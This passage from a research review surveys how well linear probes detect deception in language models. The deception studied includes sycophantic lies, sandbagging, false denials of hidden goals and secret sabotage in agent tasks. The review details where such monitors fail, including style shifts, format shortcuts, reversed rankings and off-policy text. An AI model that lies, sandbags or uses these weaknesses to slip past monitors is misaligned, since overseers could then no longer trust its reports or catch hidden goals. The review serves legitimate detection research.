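Ying and colleagues also trained a single probe on all their datasets together. On each dataset, including those with sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies, it did about as well as the best probe trained on one dataset. They conclude that general directions exist and that the narrower probes failed to find them.

This does not show that anyone could find such a direction without examples of the new kind. The joint probe's training data included sycophantic lies, and a single direction can work on several kinds of deception even when they are entirely separate, as in the bottom row of the first table. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general directions may be combinations of specific ones, and they warn that even broadly trained detectors may miss new kinds of deception.

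A better test is to train probes on all but one kind of deception and test them on the kind left out. Al Zami and colleagues did this for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with six datasets, five from Liars' Bench and one of instruction pairs. Probes trained on one dataset averaged an AUROC of 0.732 on the others, while probes trained on five together averaged 0.850 on the sixth. This improvement would be hard to explain if the kinds shared no features. The pooled probes did worst on the hazardous-question dataset, and without it they averaged 0.915.

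More variety does not always help, though. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained probes for Mistral-Small-3.1-24B on 1,000 examples from a synthetic dataset of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. They tested the probes on four Liars' Bench datasets at two depths. The best type of lie to train on varied with the dataset and the depth, but the mixture of all three was never the best. They did not test the differences for statistical significance. The three types also came from the same synthetic dataset, so mixing them may have added less variety than it appears to.

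### Erasing directions and counting them

Erasure experiments give more direct evidence of partial sharing. Ying and colleagues used LEACE, a method that removes whatever a linear probe could use to predict a chosen label. After erasing this information for one statement type, they trained a new probe on each of the other types. Each probe still worked perfectly on its own type but fell to chance on the erased one. The probes also stopped transferring to some of the remaining types but still transferred to others.

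When Ying and colleagues fitted a model of overlapping directions to the results, directions shared by three to six types of deception received the most weight. Erasing the direction for one type would have ruined the probes for every type if they all depended on a single direction, and would have left transfer among the other types unchanged if each had a wholly separate one.

Ying and colleagues used iterative nullspace projection to look for directions shared by all kinds of deception and directions specific to one kind. The method trains a probe, removes its direction from the activations, trains another probe on what remains, and repeats. When they applied it to all kinds together, they found several perpendicular directions that worked broadly. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on insider trading. After removing these directions and those shared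 by smaller groups of kinds, they could still train accurate probes on individual kinds, but most of those probes were near chance on every other kind.

In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) used the same method to count directions within a single kind of deception. They had six models argue for right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, then trained probes to tell the arguments apart. They found about 20 directions in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and nearly 100 each in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model.

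These counts show that removing one direction leaves usable information behind, but not that the model has 100 separate mechanisms for deception. For example, let $s$ be +1 for a lie and −1 for an honest response, let $n$ be unrelated noise with a standard deviation of 1, and let the activation be $(s+n,\; n)$. A probe along $(1,-1)$ cancels the noise and recovers $s$ exactly. Removing that direction leaves a score proportional to $s + 2n$, which still has an AUROC of 0.76. The method therefore finds a second "deception direction" even though only one quantity in the model, $s$, is related to deception.

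The counts also don't measure transfer, because all the data came from one task. Another kind of deception might share all 100 directions or none. Boxo and colleagues acknowledge that arguing for a wrong answer on request may not be true deception.

### The case for targeted probes

Natarajan and colleagues argue that developers should build a probe for each threat that worries them instead of looking for a universal one. The wording of the instruction pair matters a lot on both Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Gemma 2 9B, so they wrote pairs for 16 types of deception from a 1991 taxonomy, including evasion, bluff, forgery and white lies. They tested the resulting probes on ten datasets with Gemma.

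| Probe | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Standard instruction pair | 0.689 |
| Best single pair, chosen on validation data | 0.721 |
| Best taxonomy pair for each dataset, chosen on the test data | 0.797 |

Matching probes to datasets thus gained 0.108, compared with 0.032 for a better universal probe. The 0.108 is probably an overestimate because Natarajan and colleagues chose the best probe for each dataset using the same data they scored it on. To check how much this mattered, they split each dataset in half, chose the best probe on one half and ranked all 16 on the other. The chosen probe came first again 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance, so a large part of the advantage of particular probes is real.

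They also generated a synthetic dataset for each of the 16 types to test whether the probe written for a type was the right one to use. That probe beat the standard probe on 12 types and ranked in the top three on eight. Some of its best scores were on types that many other probes also detected, which suggests a common signal. The probes' scores also fell into groups. Scores from the probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies had an average correlation of 0.85, while the counterfeit probe did not group with any other. The types therefore seem closer to a spectrum than to 16 separate classes.

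Targeted probes are practical because a developer can write an instruction pair for a type of deception, such as concealment, from a description alone, without a recorded example of a model actually concealing something. But the developer has to think of the type in advance, and a good description may still produce a poor direction. On sandbagging, the best targeted probe improved the AUROC only from 0.518 to 0.657. Refitted probes were nearly perfect on most of these datasets, so the targeted probes failed to capture much of the available information.

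### Instructed and spontaneous deception

Most training data for deception probes comes from models that researchers told to lie, while developers mainly worry about models that lie without being told. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared the two in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Each prompt contained a scenario, a true fact and a question about it. The instructed version added an instruction to be honest or to deceive. The spontaneous version added only a reason to deceive, and another language model judged whether the response was deceptive.

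The difference-of-means directions for the two settings had a cosine similarity of 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission. Random directions in a space this large would have a cosine similarity of about 0.011, so the directions for the two settings are substantially similar but far from identical.

Probes transferred better from spontaneous to instructed deception than in the other direction. Probes trained on spontaneous deception had an AUROC of 0.999 on instructed deception. The best probes trained on instructed deception reached 0.918 on spontaneous deception, compared with 0.981 for probes trained on spontaneous examples.

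The two-feature example from the previous section shows one way this can happen. The probe that relied on role-play style did badly once style stopped being informative, but a probe trained where only the deception feature matters would keep its accuracy in the opposite direction. Instructed deception may likewise have extra features, such as traces of the instruction, that spontaneous deception lacks. Luikham similarly suggests that the noisier labels in the spontaneous data may have stopped the probe from relying on features specific to the setting.

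Despite the 0.918, the probes Luikham trained on instructed data to distinguish fabrication, omission and honesty did poorly on spontaneous deception. They correctly classified 99.5% of honest responses, but only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions, compared with 33% for guessing.

A direction that the model actually uses to produce deception would be more likely to appear in new kinds than one that merely correlates with it. Steering experiments test for this by adding a direction to the activations while the model writes. The results conflict:

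- Luikham added the instructed fabrication direction on spontaneous prompts, and the average fabrication score rose from 6 to 85 out of 100.
- *Rift* (2026) reports a direction that separates lies from honest answers across model architectures with an AUROC of 0.93. Adding it to a small Qwen model did not produce a specific false answer in any of eight trials.
- Ying and colleagues found that most domain-specific directions could make a model favour correct answers more strongly, while the general direction had a slight opposite effect.

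Luikham's steering result is also weaker evidence for a shared detection direction than it appears, because the most effective steering directions came from the last token of the prompt. At that token, the spontaneous and instructed directions were nearly perpendicular, and a probe could hardly detect spontaneous deception.

### Lies about what the model knows

In the hazardous-question dataset from Liars' Bench, a lie and an honest denial can be the same sentence. Moustafa and colleagues' probes, trained on other lies, usually scored the honest responses as more deceptive than the lies, with an AUROC of about 0.14. A probe trained on part of this dataset reached 0.94, but it also had the advantage of reading the model's activations after a follow-up question about whether the model had just been deceptive.

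Moustafa and colleagues suggest that the model represents denials of hazardous knowledge in the opposite way from direct fabrications. Al Zami and colleagues' results on Llama make a fixed reversal less likely, because an instruction-pair probe had an AUROC of 0.109 at layer 20 but a probe trained the same way at layer 40 had 0.936. High scores are hard to interpret too, because nearly all the lies in this dataset are denials and most honest responses are not. Checking whether a response denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916 without reading any activations.

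To find a more general direction, Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, prompted two small Llama models to play eight deceptive personas, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower. They averaged the activations for each persona and found the few directions along which the personas varied most. They then trained probes using only an activation's position along the top three directions, which leaves the probes much less room to fit accidental features.

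These probes transferred better than ordinary ones between most pairs of datasets but did somewhat worse on the datasets they were trained on. The sycophancy datasets split into two groups, and ordinary probes transferred well within each group but poorly between them. A shared set of directions built from both deceptive and sycophantic personas improved many of the weak transfers. A single label like sycophancy may therefore cover more than one class, though the persona directions still captured something the datasets have in common.

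Al Zami and colleagues tried the method on larger models. On Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the three-direction probe transferred worse than an ordinary one, with an average AUROC of 0.639 compared with 0.732. They had more success with a single persona direction, the average deceptive persona minus the average honest one. All the original deceptive personas controlled what they disclosed, so the researchers added four that pretend not to know things and six honest counterparts.

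They also built a knowledge direction without using any lies. They took 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. They inserted the same denial after every question as the model's reply, so the reply's wording could not affect the direction. The direction is the average activation for the answerable questions minus the average for the unanswerable ones.

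| AUROC | Llama 70B | Qwen 72B | Mistral 24B | Gemma 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer, ordinary probe trained on one dataset | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Transfer, expanded persona direction | 0.92 | 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Matched wording, best persona direction | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Matched wording, knowledge direction | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| Matched wording, upper limit for random directions | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.62 |

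The last three rows compare lies with honest denials that use the same words or, on Gemma, the same opening sentence. The upper limit is the AUROC that 97.5% of random directions fall below. It is well above 0.5 because the lies and honest denials answer different questions, so even a random direction can partly separate them by topic.

The expanded persona direction transferred well on three models but failed on Qwen, even after Al Zami and colleagues got Qwen to stay in character much more often. On lies about knowledge, however, the persona direction mostly tracked wording. When the wording was matched, persona directions did no better than the best random directions, except on Mistral. The knowledge direction beat the best random directions on Llama and Mistral, and narrowly on Qwen. Gemma had only 34 lies in this comparison, too few to draw a conclusion.

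Knowledge does not seem to be a universal signal either. Some models in Liars' Bench were trained to conceal a user's gender, which is also a lie about knowledge. The knowledge direction detected these lies on Llama, with an AUROC of 0.861 against a random limit of 0.824, but scored only 0.440 on Mistral. On Gemma it reversed for lies told on instruction, with an AUROC of 0.277. Al Zami and colleagues also tested the sum of the knowledge and persona directions on eight datasets from an outside lie-detection competition. The sum averaged 0.657, compared with 0.784 for an ordinary instruction-pair probe.

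The best results on such lies come from a more complex probe trained on far more varied data. For *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) assembled 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of data. Almost all the falsehoods contradict something earlier in the same transcript, so a reader could spot them. They then tested the probes on falsehoods that nobody could identify from the text alone. In one test, two fine-tuned models deny having the same hidden goal, but only one is lying. The probe separated the two sets of denials with an AUROC of 0.995. At a threshold set on the training distribution, it caught 94% of the lies with a 3% false alarm rate.

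This is strong evidence that a probe can learn information from some kinds of deception that also helps it detect others. It is weaker evidence for a shared direction, because this probe is a small transformer that combines information from many tokens and six layers. The comparison also involves two different fine-tuned models, so the probe might be responding to some other difference between them, although that difference would have to shift the probe's score the right way by chance.

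It is unclear whether the probe's extra complexity or the training data's extra variety matters more. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) found in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that as probes got larger, they kept improving on types of lie absent from their training data, but that access to more layers did not always help. Moustafa and colleagues, who trained on far less varied data, found no consistent gain from nonlinear probes.

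### What this means for tight clusters

In the model with shared and private directions, making clusters tighter multiplies every SNR by the same factor. If the spread halves and the cosine between kinds is 0.5, the AUROC of a probe trained on four kinds of deception rises from 0.91 to 0.996 on a fifth. If the cosine is zero, the AUROC rises from 0.86 to 0.98 on the four training kinds but stays at 0.50 on the fifth. A developer who tested the probe only on the training kinds would see a large improvement in both cases.

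Fine-tuning a model to pull all known kinds of deception into one compact cluster has the same limitation. A new kind will join the cluster only if it has a feature that the training tied to the cluster. If sycophantic lies share little with other falsehoods, as in the chat models that Ying and colleagues tested, a cluster built from the other falsehoods may not include them.

Such training could make some new kinds of deception harder to detect. If merging the known kinds weakens features that only a few of them share, and a new kind depends on those features, even a refitted probe would receive a weaker signal.

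## When a cluster reflects the format of the training data

A probe can fail on a new kind of deception because it never learned to detect deception. In a small dataset, lies and honest answers usually differ in other ways, such as length, tone or whether the reply begins with "No". Features like these are called shortcuts. They predict the label in the training data but have no fixed connection to what the label means. Shortcuts can produce very tight clusters because format often varies less than behaviour within a class.

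### Many directions fit a small dataset

The role-play data in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, by Yoo and Skapars, contain 59 honest and 172 deceptive responses. The model they studied, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, has activations of 4,096 dimensions. More than 3,800 of those dimensions are therefore perpendicular to all 231 training activations. If $w$ separates the training data and $u$ is any vector in the perpendicular space, then

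$$(w + u) \cdot z = w \cdot z$$

for every training activation $z$. The directions $w$ and $w + u$ are indistinguishable on the source, but they can rank new responses in completely different orders.

A penalty on large weights selects a direction with no component in the perpendicular space. The probe therefore gives no weight to features that never varied in the source, including any that a new kind of deception depends on. Among the features that did vary, the penalty favours those with a large gap between the classes, whether they reflect deception or format, because a small weight on them is enough.

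Suppose honest and deceptive training responses differ in ten uncorrelated features, all with the same gap and the same spread. One feature reflects deception and nine reflect format. The best direction for the source gives all ten features equal weight. On a target without the format differences, the gap along this direction is a tenth as large but the spread is unchanged, so the SNR falls to a tenth. An SNR of 10 on the source, which gives an AUROC of practically 1, becomes an SNR of 1 on the target, which gives an AUROC of 0.76.

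A probe that used only the deception feature would have an SNR of 3.16 and an AUROC of 0.987 on both datasets. But its Fisher distance on the source dataset would be 10 instead of 100, so a developer who chose the probe with the tightest source clusters would choose the wrong one.

### What probes detect besides lying

On *All Science Papers*, a web page summarising Apollo Research's work, the team suspects that its own probe partly detects text about deception instead of deceptive text, because the probe fires far less on the unrelated Alpaca responses. The team's role-play probe, by contrast, separated lies from honest answers well but not from the unrelated control responses.

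Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested both Apollo probes on responses that resemble deception but mislead nobody. Some were sarcastic or came from a game in which only wrong answers count. In others, the model played an alien or a medieval peasant who does not know the facts, or it recited, paraphrased or translated a deceptive line from the prompt. The probes often flagged these honest responses as deceptive. Accurately translating someone else's lie is not lying, but some of the alarms may come from detecting falsity, since the sarcastic and game responses do contain false statements.

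Von Klinski and colleagues identified some of the shortcuts more precisely. They had three models answer 1,486 factual questions twice, once as an ordinary assistant and once as one of 15 characters who reject the facts, such as a flat-earther or a Ptolemaic astronomer. Most earlier probes separated the two sets of answers well, but the system prompt alone is enough to separate them perfectly. The researchers therefore put both answers under the character's prompt, so that only the answers differed.

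They also built a test in which the honest response disobeys an instruction and the lie follows it. The user asks for 7 + 6, and the system prompt requires an answer in square brackets. The honest response is "(13)", and the lie is "[11]". The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

| Probe's training data | Each answer under its own prompt | Both answers under the character's prompt | Truth against obedience |
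|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction pairs | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play scenes | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| The same statements, plus forced wrong answers | 0.981 | 0.975 | 1.000 |

The low scores in the last column suggest that these probes treat disobedience as a sign of lying. The two tend to occur together in the training data. In the fourth row, the user asks the model to state a fact, so a false statement also disobeys the user. In an instruction pair, both replies are true facts, so the one labelled deceptive tends to disobey the instruction to be deceptive. Dropping the last five tokens should weaken this cue but evidently does not remove it.

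The last row shows the effect of training on data in which neither obedience nor the likelihood of a response predicts the label. Von Klinski and colleagues achieved this by adding questions with an instruction such as "No matter the question, always answer with No", each paired with both possible answers. For example, when the question is whether oxygen has the symbol O, "Yes" is honest but disobeys the instruction, while "No" is false but follows it. The last two rows cover the same topics, so the improvement comes from the new format.

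The score of 1.000 is weaker evidence than the improvement on the characters' answers, from 0.885 to 0.975, because the researchers designed the training data to remove the shortcut that the test measures. Other shortcuts surely remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the obedience test and on two similar tests for likelihood and a character's private beliefs, but it scored only 0.171 when both answers appeared under the character's prompt.

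### Components that transfer and components that don't

If a probe's direction mixes deception with format, removing the format part should improve transfer. Yoo and Skapars tried this with principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much a dataset's activations vary along them. They computed the first 100 components of the role-play activations at layer 15, then trained logistic regressions using only some of them.

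The targets were sandbagging and two insider-trading tests. In one insider-trading test, a model reports a trade to its manager, and in the other, it confirms that it had not used a tip. On each target, the ordinary role-play probe did worse than a probe trained on that target using only these 100 components. The components therefore contained the information needed to do better, but the role-play probe weighted them badly.

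A greedy search found much better subsets. It started with no components and tried adding each of the 100 in turn, training a probe on role-play data with each candidate set and measuring its AUROC on the target. It kept the component that helped most and repeated the process until no addition raised the AUROC by more than 0.001. It selected an average of 15 components for the trading reports, 8 for the confirmations and 14 for sandbagging. On the trading reports and sandbagging, the resulting probes performed nearly as well as probes trained on the target.

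The search needs labelled target examples to choose the components, even though the probe's weights come only from role-play data. Yoo and Skapars limited overfitting by scoring each subset on target examples held out of the search, but a developer facing an unseen kind of deception would have no labelled examples and so could not run the search. The result shows that a good direction exists within the source components, but not how to find it without target labels.

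When Yoo and Skapars kept only the components with the most influence on the role-play probe, it transferred no better than with the full activations. Of the 15 most influential components, the greedy search selected one for the trading reports, one for sandbagging and none for the confirmations. Many of the 15 are among the first components, which capture the most variation in the role-play data, while the search often selected components numbered above 40.

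Choosing the components that best separate the target's own classes also failed in some cases, and on sandbagging it ranked responses worse than chance. This is probably because a component can separate honest from deceptive responses in both the source and target datasets, but in opposite directions. The probe takes the sign of each weight from the source, so such a component shifts the target scores the wrong way.

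Yoo and Skapars then looked for a method that needs no target data. For each component, they showed OpenAI's GPT-5-mini the eight role-play examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest. The model described how the two groups differed and rated from 1 to 10 how useful that difference would be for detecting deception elsewhere. No component scored above 6. The researchers kept the 19 that scored 6 in two separate runs.

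| Components available to the probe | Target labels needed | Trading reports | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full activations | No | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 chosen from descriptions | No | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Greedy selection | Yes | 0.929 | 0.832 |

On the trading reports, the ordinary probe scored 0.706, the descriptions 0.881 and the greedy probe 0.929, so the descriptions closed 78% of the gap between the other two. On sandbagging they closed only 25%. The 19 components with the most variance did far worse on both targets, so the gain does not come simply from using fewer dimensions. The ordinary probe already did so well on the confirmations that the comparison there is not very informative.

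Some of the descriptions are consistent with a shortcut. The role-play probe relied heavily on a component that contrasts forceful with less forceful speech, which GPT-5-mini rated 3. The greedy search chose, for two targets, a component that contrasts denying or deflecting with giving details, which GPT-5-mini rated 6. But for the same two targets, the search also chose a component that GPT-5-mini described as medical and leave-related language versus project updates and rated 3. Either the description misses what that component encodes, or features that look superficial sometimes transfer. Yoo and Skapars did not test what the components do by removing them while the model was running.

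Restricting a probe to fewer components cannot increase the Fisher distance between the source classes, and usually reduces it. The subsets that transferred best therefore separated the source classes no more tightly than the full set did, and probably less tightly. A developer who chose components by source tightness would have had no reason to prefer those subsets.

### A change of style

Style is an easier shortcut to study because researchers can change it while keeping the task the same. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained probes on four sizes of Gemma 3, from 1 to 27 billion parameters, using prompts that tell the model to be honest or deceptive. On ordinary test data, every AUROC was at least 0.998. Kumar then applied eight styles, including pirate speech, slang, poetry and sarcasm. A summary of *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* gives these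 averages for the two sizes that Kumar also retrained:

| Training data | Test data | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral style only | All eight styles | 0.759 | 0.485 |
| Neutral plus four styles | The same four styles | 0.997 | 1.000 |
| Neutral plus four styles | The other four styles | 0.979 | 0.983 |

The larger model's probe performed better than the smaller model's on neutral data but worse on styled data. A style that shifted all activations by the same amount would make the threshold inaccurate but leave the AUROC within that style unchanged. The collapse in AUROC therefore means that style changed how far apart honest and deceptive responses were along the probe's direction, or how widely they were spread along it.

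Adding four styles to the training data restored nearly perfect ranking on four other styles. The activations already contained the information needed for this ranking, but nothing in the neutral data led the probe to rely on it. Kumar concludes that the larger model's fragility came from narrow training data rather than from the model's size.

However, the recovery covers only new styles, not new kinds of deception. In all these conditions a system prompt tells the model whether to lie, and the probe may be detecting the prompt. According to the summary, the model may have answered correctly in 29% to 41% of the responses labelled deceptive. If a detector of false statements scored those correct answers like honest ones, its AUROC against Kumar's labels could not exceed 0.71 + 0.29/2, or about 0.86. The probes scored 0.998, so they must be responding to the instruction, or to an intention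 to deceive that the model failed to carry out.

Kumar also tested several explanations of what the probes measure, including that deception lies along a single direction. Probes using only the first principal component scored between 0.61 and 0.80, while probes using five components scored above 0.90 for every model. The direction of greatest variation is therefore not the deception direction, but deception could still lie along some other single direction, because a linear probe on five components still scores responses along one direction in the full space.

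Poor transfer between datasets is stronger evidence against a universal direction. Kumar tested whether the probes failed only because each dataset has a different best layer. Retraining the probe on source data at the target's best layer lowered AUROC by 0.048 on the 12-billion-parameter model and 0.028 on the largest, so layer choice does not explain the poor transfer.

Kumar compared each domain's components with what appears when the labels are shuffled, and none stood out. Probes with five or more components still worked, which suggests that many weak features contribute, rather than a small set of components that each carry a clear signal. A probe can easily miss these weak features when a strong format feature is available.

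The last candidate was entropy, the model's uncertainty about its next token, which might rise when the model has to invent an answer. The probes were not simply measuring this uncertainty, since the correlation between their scores and entropy never exceeded 0.454 in absolute value, and removing the part of the scores that entropy explains lowered the AUROC by at most 0.004.

### Reversed rankings on small models

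A 2026 replication of the Apollo experiment tested transfer on five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Its author first recalculated Apollo's nine published AUROCs from the released scores and got exactly the same values. For each small model, the author then trained separate probes on role-play, insider trading and sandbagging, and tested each probe on the other two datasets.

The average AUROC within a dataset was between 0.88 and 0.91, depending on the model, but over the 30 tests across datasets it was 0.468. Probes trained on role-play ranked sandbagging responses backwards on all five models, with AUROCs from 0.157 to 0.273. Reversing the scores would raise the AUROCs to between 0.73 and 0.84, but as the two-feature example showed, nobody can tell that a ranking needs reversing without labelled examples.

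These figures are weaker evidence about deception than they appear. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct generated all the responses, and the small models only processed them, so a "deceptive" label describes the large model's behavior. A 1-billion-parameter model probably could not produce many of the answers that the large model withheld, yet probes on it still separated sandbagging from honest answers with an AUROC of at least 0.99.

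The topic of the question may explain this. The sandbagging data mix general-knowledge questions with questions about hazardous subjects, and nearly all the deliberate failures are on the hazardous ones. Classifying responses only by which collection the question came from gives an AUROC of 0.946. A probe could therefore form two tight clusters here without representing deception. Similarly, in the hazardous-question data from Liars' Bench, the wording of a denial was almost enough to predict the label.

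The responses also differ in format. The role-play responses are free dialogue, while the sandbagging responses contain reasoning, tags and a multiple-choice answer. In a follow-up on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the same author replaced each sandbagging response with a fixed sentence that stated the chosen answer. The author compared probes that average activations over the whole response with probes that average only the last four tokens.

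| Tokens averaged | Original responses | Fixed sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 |

The same rewriting raised the AUROC by 0.207 under one rule for choosing tokens and lowered it by 0.192 under the other, a difference of 0.400 (95% interval 0.350 to 0.448). Whether a ranking looks reversed can therefore depend on the choice of tokens, which studies often mention only briefly.

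The follow-up does not establish why the original rankings were reversed. Removing the tags alone did not help in earlier trials. Substituting the fixed sentence also removes the reasoning in which the large model decided to fail, so the "deceptive" label may no longer describe anything in the text.

Yoo and Skapars's result is a reason not to trust any single score too much. On the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, their role-play probe had an AUROC of 0.606 on Apollo's sandbagging data, while the replication's probe had 0.157. Both probes averaged over the whole response, but they differed in layer (15 and roughly 9 of 32), rules for excluding ambiguous examples, and scaling. These choices were enough to turn a weak probe into a strongly reversed one.

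### Text the model did not write

Text is off-policy if the model being probed did not write it. Instruction pairs are off-policy, and so were all the responses in the small-model replication. Off-policy lies are easy to produce and label, but a model may process a lie it reads differently from one it tells. Gupta and colleagues cite work by Kirch and colleagues, who found that probes can become unreliable when they move from off-policy text to the model's own text, or to a new subject area. Of the eight behaviours that Kirch and colleagues studied, deception had the largest drop in AUROC when the subject area changed.

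The change of author and the change of content are hard to separate, but a comparison by von Klinski and colleagues helps. They first placed both the honest and the false answer under the character's prompt, which made the honest answer off-policy, meaning text the model would not normally have written there. The average AUROC of the ten probes they tested fell from 0.778 to 0.676. When they placed both answers under the ordinary assistant prompt, the false answer was off-policy instead. The average rose to 0.798, and the "Did you lie?" probe reached 0.991, up from 0.328 under the character's prompt.

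Off-policy text alone therefore cannot explain the earlier drop. Under the assistant prompt, the false answer is also unlikely and disobedient, so a probe that relies on either shortcut would still classify it correctly. The same probe would misclassify it under the character's prompt, where the false answer is likely and obedient. The high scores under the assistant prompt could come from these shortcuts, so they do not show that off-policy training is safe.

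### Broad training data

Hollinsworth and colleagues offer the best evidence that probes trained on text the model did not write can still generalize. None of the models they probed wrote more than 3% of the training transcripts, and most wrote none. To remove shortcuts, they used equal numbers of honest and deceptive transcripts, controlled for length and number of messages, and took no more than 8,000 transcripts from any one family of data. Where a family includes responses that a model wrote itself, they added responses written by others so that authorship would not predict the label.

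About three quarters of the transcripts come from existing datasets with a question added at the end, such as "Did you answer accurately?" The original answer and the reply to this question can each be honest or deceptive, which gives four combinations. A "Yes" is honest only if the original answer was true. The probe therefore cannot succeed by detecting the word "Yes" or deception earlier in the conversation.

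At test time, the researchers often supply both possible replies and subtract one score from the other. For a linear probe, the result is

$$w \cdot z_{\text{No}} - w \cdot z_{\text{Yes}},$$

where the two activations follow the same conversation and differ only in the reply. Anything about the conversation's topic or style that adds the same amount to both scores cancels out. Neither the instruction pairs nor the role-play probes have this protection.

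The probes transferred to a very different setting, in which models work as agents and secretly pursue a task the user did not ask for. The best AUROCs were 0.987 on SHADE-Arena and 0.980 on BashArena, two sets of such tasks. On politically sensitive questions that Chinese models often answer falsely, all four types of probe scored at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest.

One of the four probe types averages ordinary linear probes from six layers. On SHADE-Arena, it scored within 0.05 of the more complex types on most of the larger models. The exception was Kimi K3, where it scored 0.89 and the two most complex probes scored 0.98. Since a linear probe benefits too, much of the improvement over earlier deception probes seems to come from the data and the appended question.

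It is less clear whether variety or quantity matters more. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on between 3,000 and 152,980 transcripts, and performance on SHADE-Arena was still rising at the largest size. But even the smallest training sets contained an equal number of transcripts from each of the 28 families, so the experiment varied quantity while holding variety fixed.

On SHADE-Arena, the appended question also makes the test data look more like the training data. After each action, the researchers add the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", and the probe judges whether "No" would be a lie. The probe therefore does not have to recognise sabotage directly. The sabotage is new, but a false denial in reply to a direct question is the most common format in the training data. This is a sensible way for a monitor to turn an unfamiliar kind of deception into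 a familiar one, provided the developer can think of a question that a deceptive model would have to answer falsely.

A probe's ability to detect a lie also depends on whether the model represents the relevant fact when asked about it. In one test, a model trained to underperform on mathematics denied having that goal, and the probe separated its denials from honest ones with an AUROC of only 0.63. When the conversation included an example of the model underperforming, the AUROC rose to 0.93. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not have believed it had the goal until it saw the example. If so, its earlier denials were not lies, and no probe could have detected them as lies.

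## What harmful-intent probes add

A harmful-intent probe uses a model's activations as it processes a user's request to estimate, before the model answers, how likely the request is to seek help with something harmful. Google DeepMind already runs such probes on Gemini to catch people seeking help with cyberattacks, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*.

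Researchers build harmful-intent probes in much the same way as deception probes but have far more data to test them on. A person can usually label a request as harmful or harmless by reading it, whereas labelling a lie requires evidence of what the model believes. There are now dozens of public datasets of harmful requests, so researchers can run tests that are hard to run for deception, such as training on 16 datasets and testing on a 17th.

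Harmfulness is a property of the request, while deception is a property of what the model does. A classifier that reads only the text could in principle label nearly all requests correctly, but it couldn't tell whether a model that denies knowing an answer is lying, because that depends on whether the model knows it. Results on harmful requests therefore can't show whether sandbagging and sycophantic lying share a direction.

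Harmful-intent probes are better evidence about the probing method than about deception. They help show whether a frozen linear probe still ranks examples correctly, and whether its threshold still works, when the data change. Failures probably carry over to deception more readily than successes. Probes that do poorly with clear labels and plenty of data are unlikely to do better on deception, where examples are fewer and labels are less certain. A success may depend on the distinctive vocabulary of dangerous subjects, which lies don't have.

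### The case for a stable direction

The strongest positive results come from *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026). The study covers 12 models of 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters from four families, each with a base version, a chat version and a version edited to stop refusing requests. For each model, Llorente-Saguer fitted a direction on 100 direct harmful instructions from AdvBench and 100 ordinary requests from Alpaca.

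Every AdvBench request ends in a full stop and almost no Alpaca request does, so a classifier that checks only the final punctuation has an AUROC above 0.99. Llorente-Saguer removed the punctuation before fitting anything.

The tests included three sources not used in fitting: HarmBench and JailbreakBench for harmful requests, and XSTest for harmless requests that sound alarming, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" The table gives AUROCs averaged over the 12 models.

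| Harmful requests | Against Alpaca | Against XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (used for fitting) | 0.992 | 0.998 |
| HarmBench | 0.961 | 0.979 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.962 | 0.975 |

The lowest AUROC for any one model on the new harmful sources was 0.941. XSTest, which is meant to be the hard case, was easier than Alpaca. This may be because XSTest is mostly questions and the harmful sources are mostly commands, so phrasing helps to separate them.

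The direction is stable only when the activations are read the same way. Llorente-Saguer's main method takes each coordinate's highest value across the request's tokens. An alternative reads only the last token of the chat template, the fixed text that surrounds a request. On the four chat models, the two methods' directions were about 73° apart at the same layer (a cosine of roughly 0.3). Each direction still achieved an AUROC between 0.91 and 0.99 on the other method's activations.

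*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that chat models encode harmfulness at the end of the request and refusal at the end of the template. A direction fitted at the end of the template may therefore partly detect that the model is about to refuse.

Llorente-Saguer also removed the difference-of-means direction and fitted a new probe on what remained. With the main method, the AUROC fell to an average of 0.598 on the chat models, which Llorente-Saguer interprets as evidence that the signal is concentrated in one direction. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because removing the difference between two class means makes the means coincide along every direction in the training data, which leaves a new linear probe little to use. In the earlier example with activations $(s+n,\;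 n)$, removing the difference of means would leave only noise, although removing the direction $(1,-1)$ left a probe with an AUROC of 0.76.

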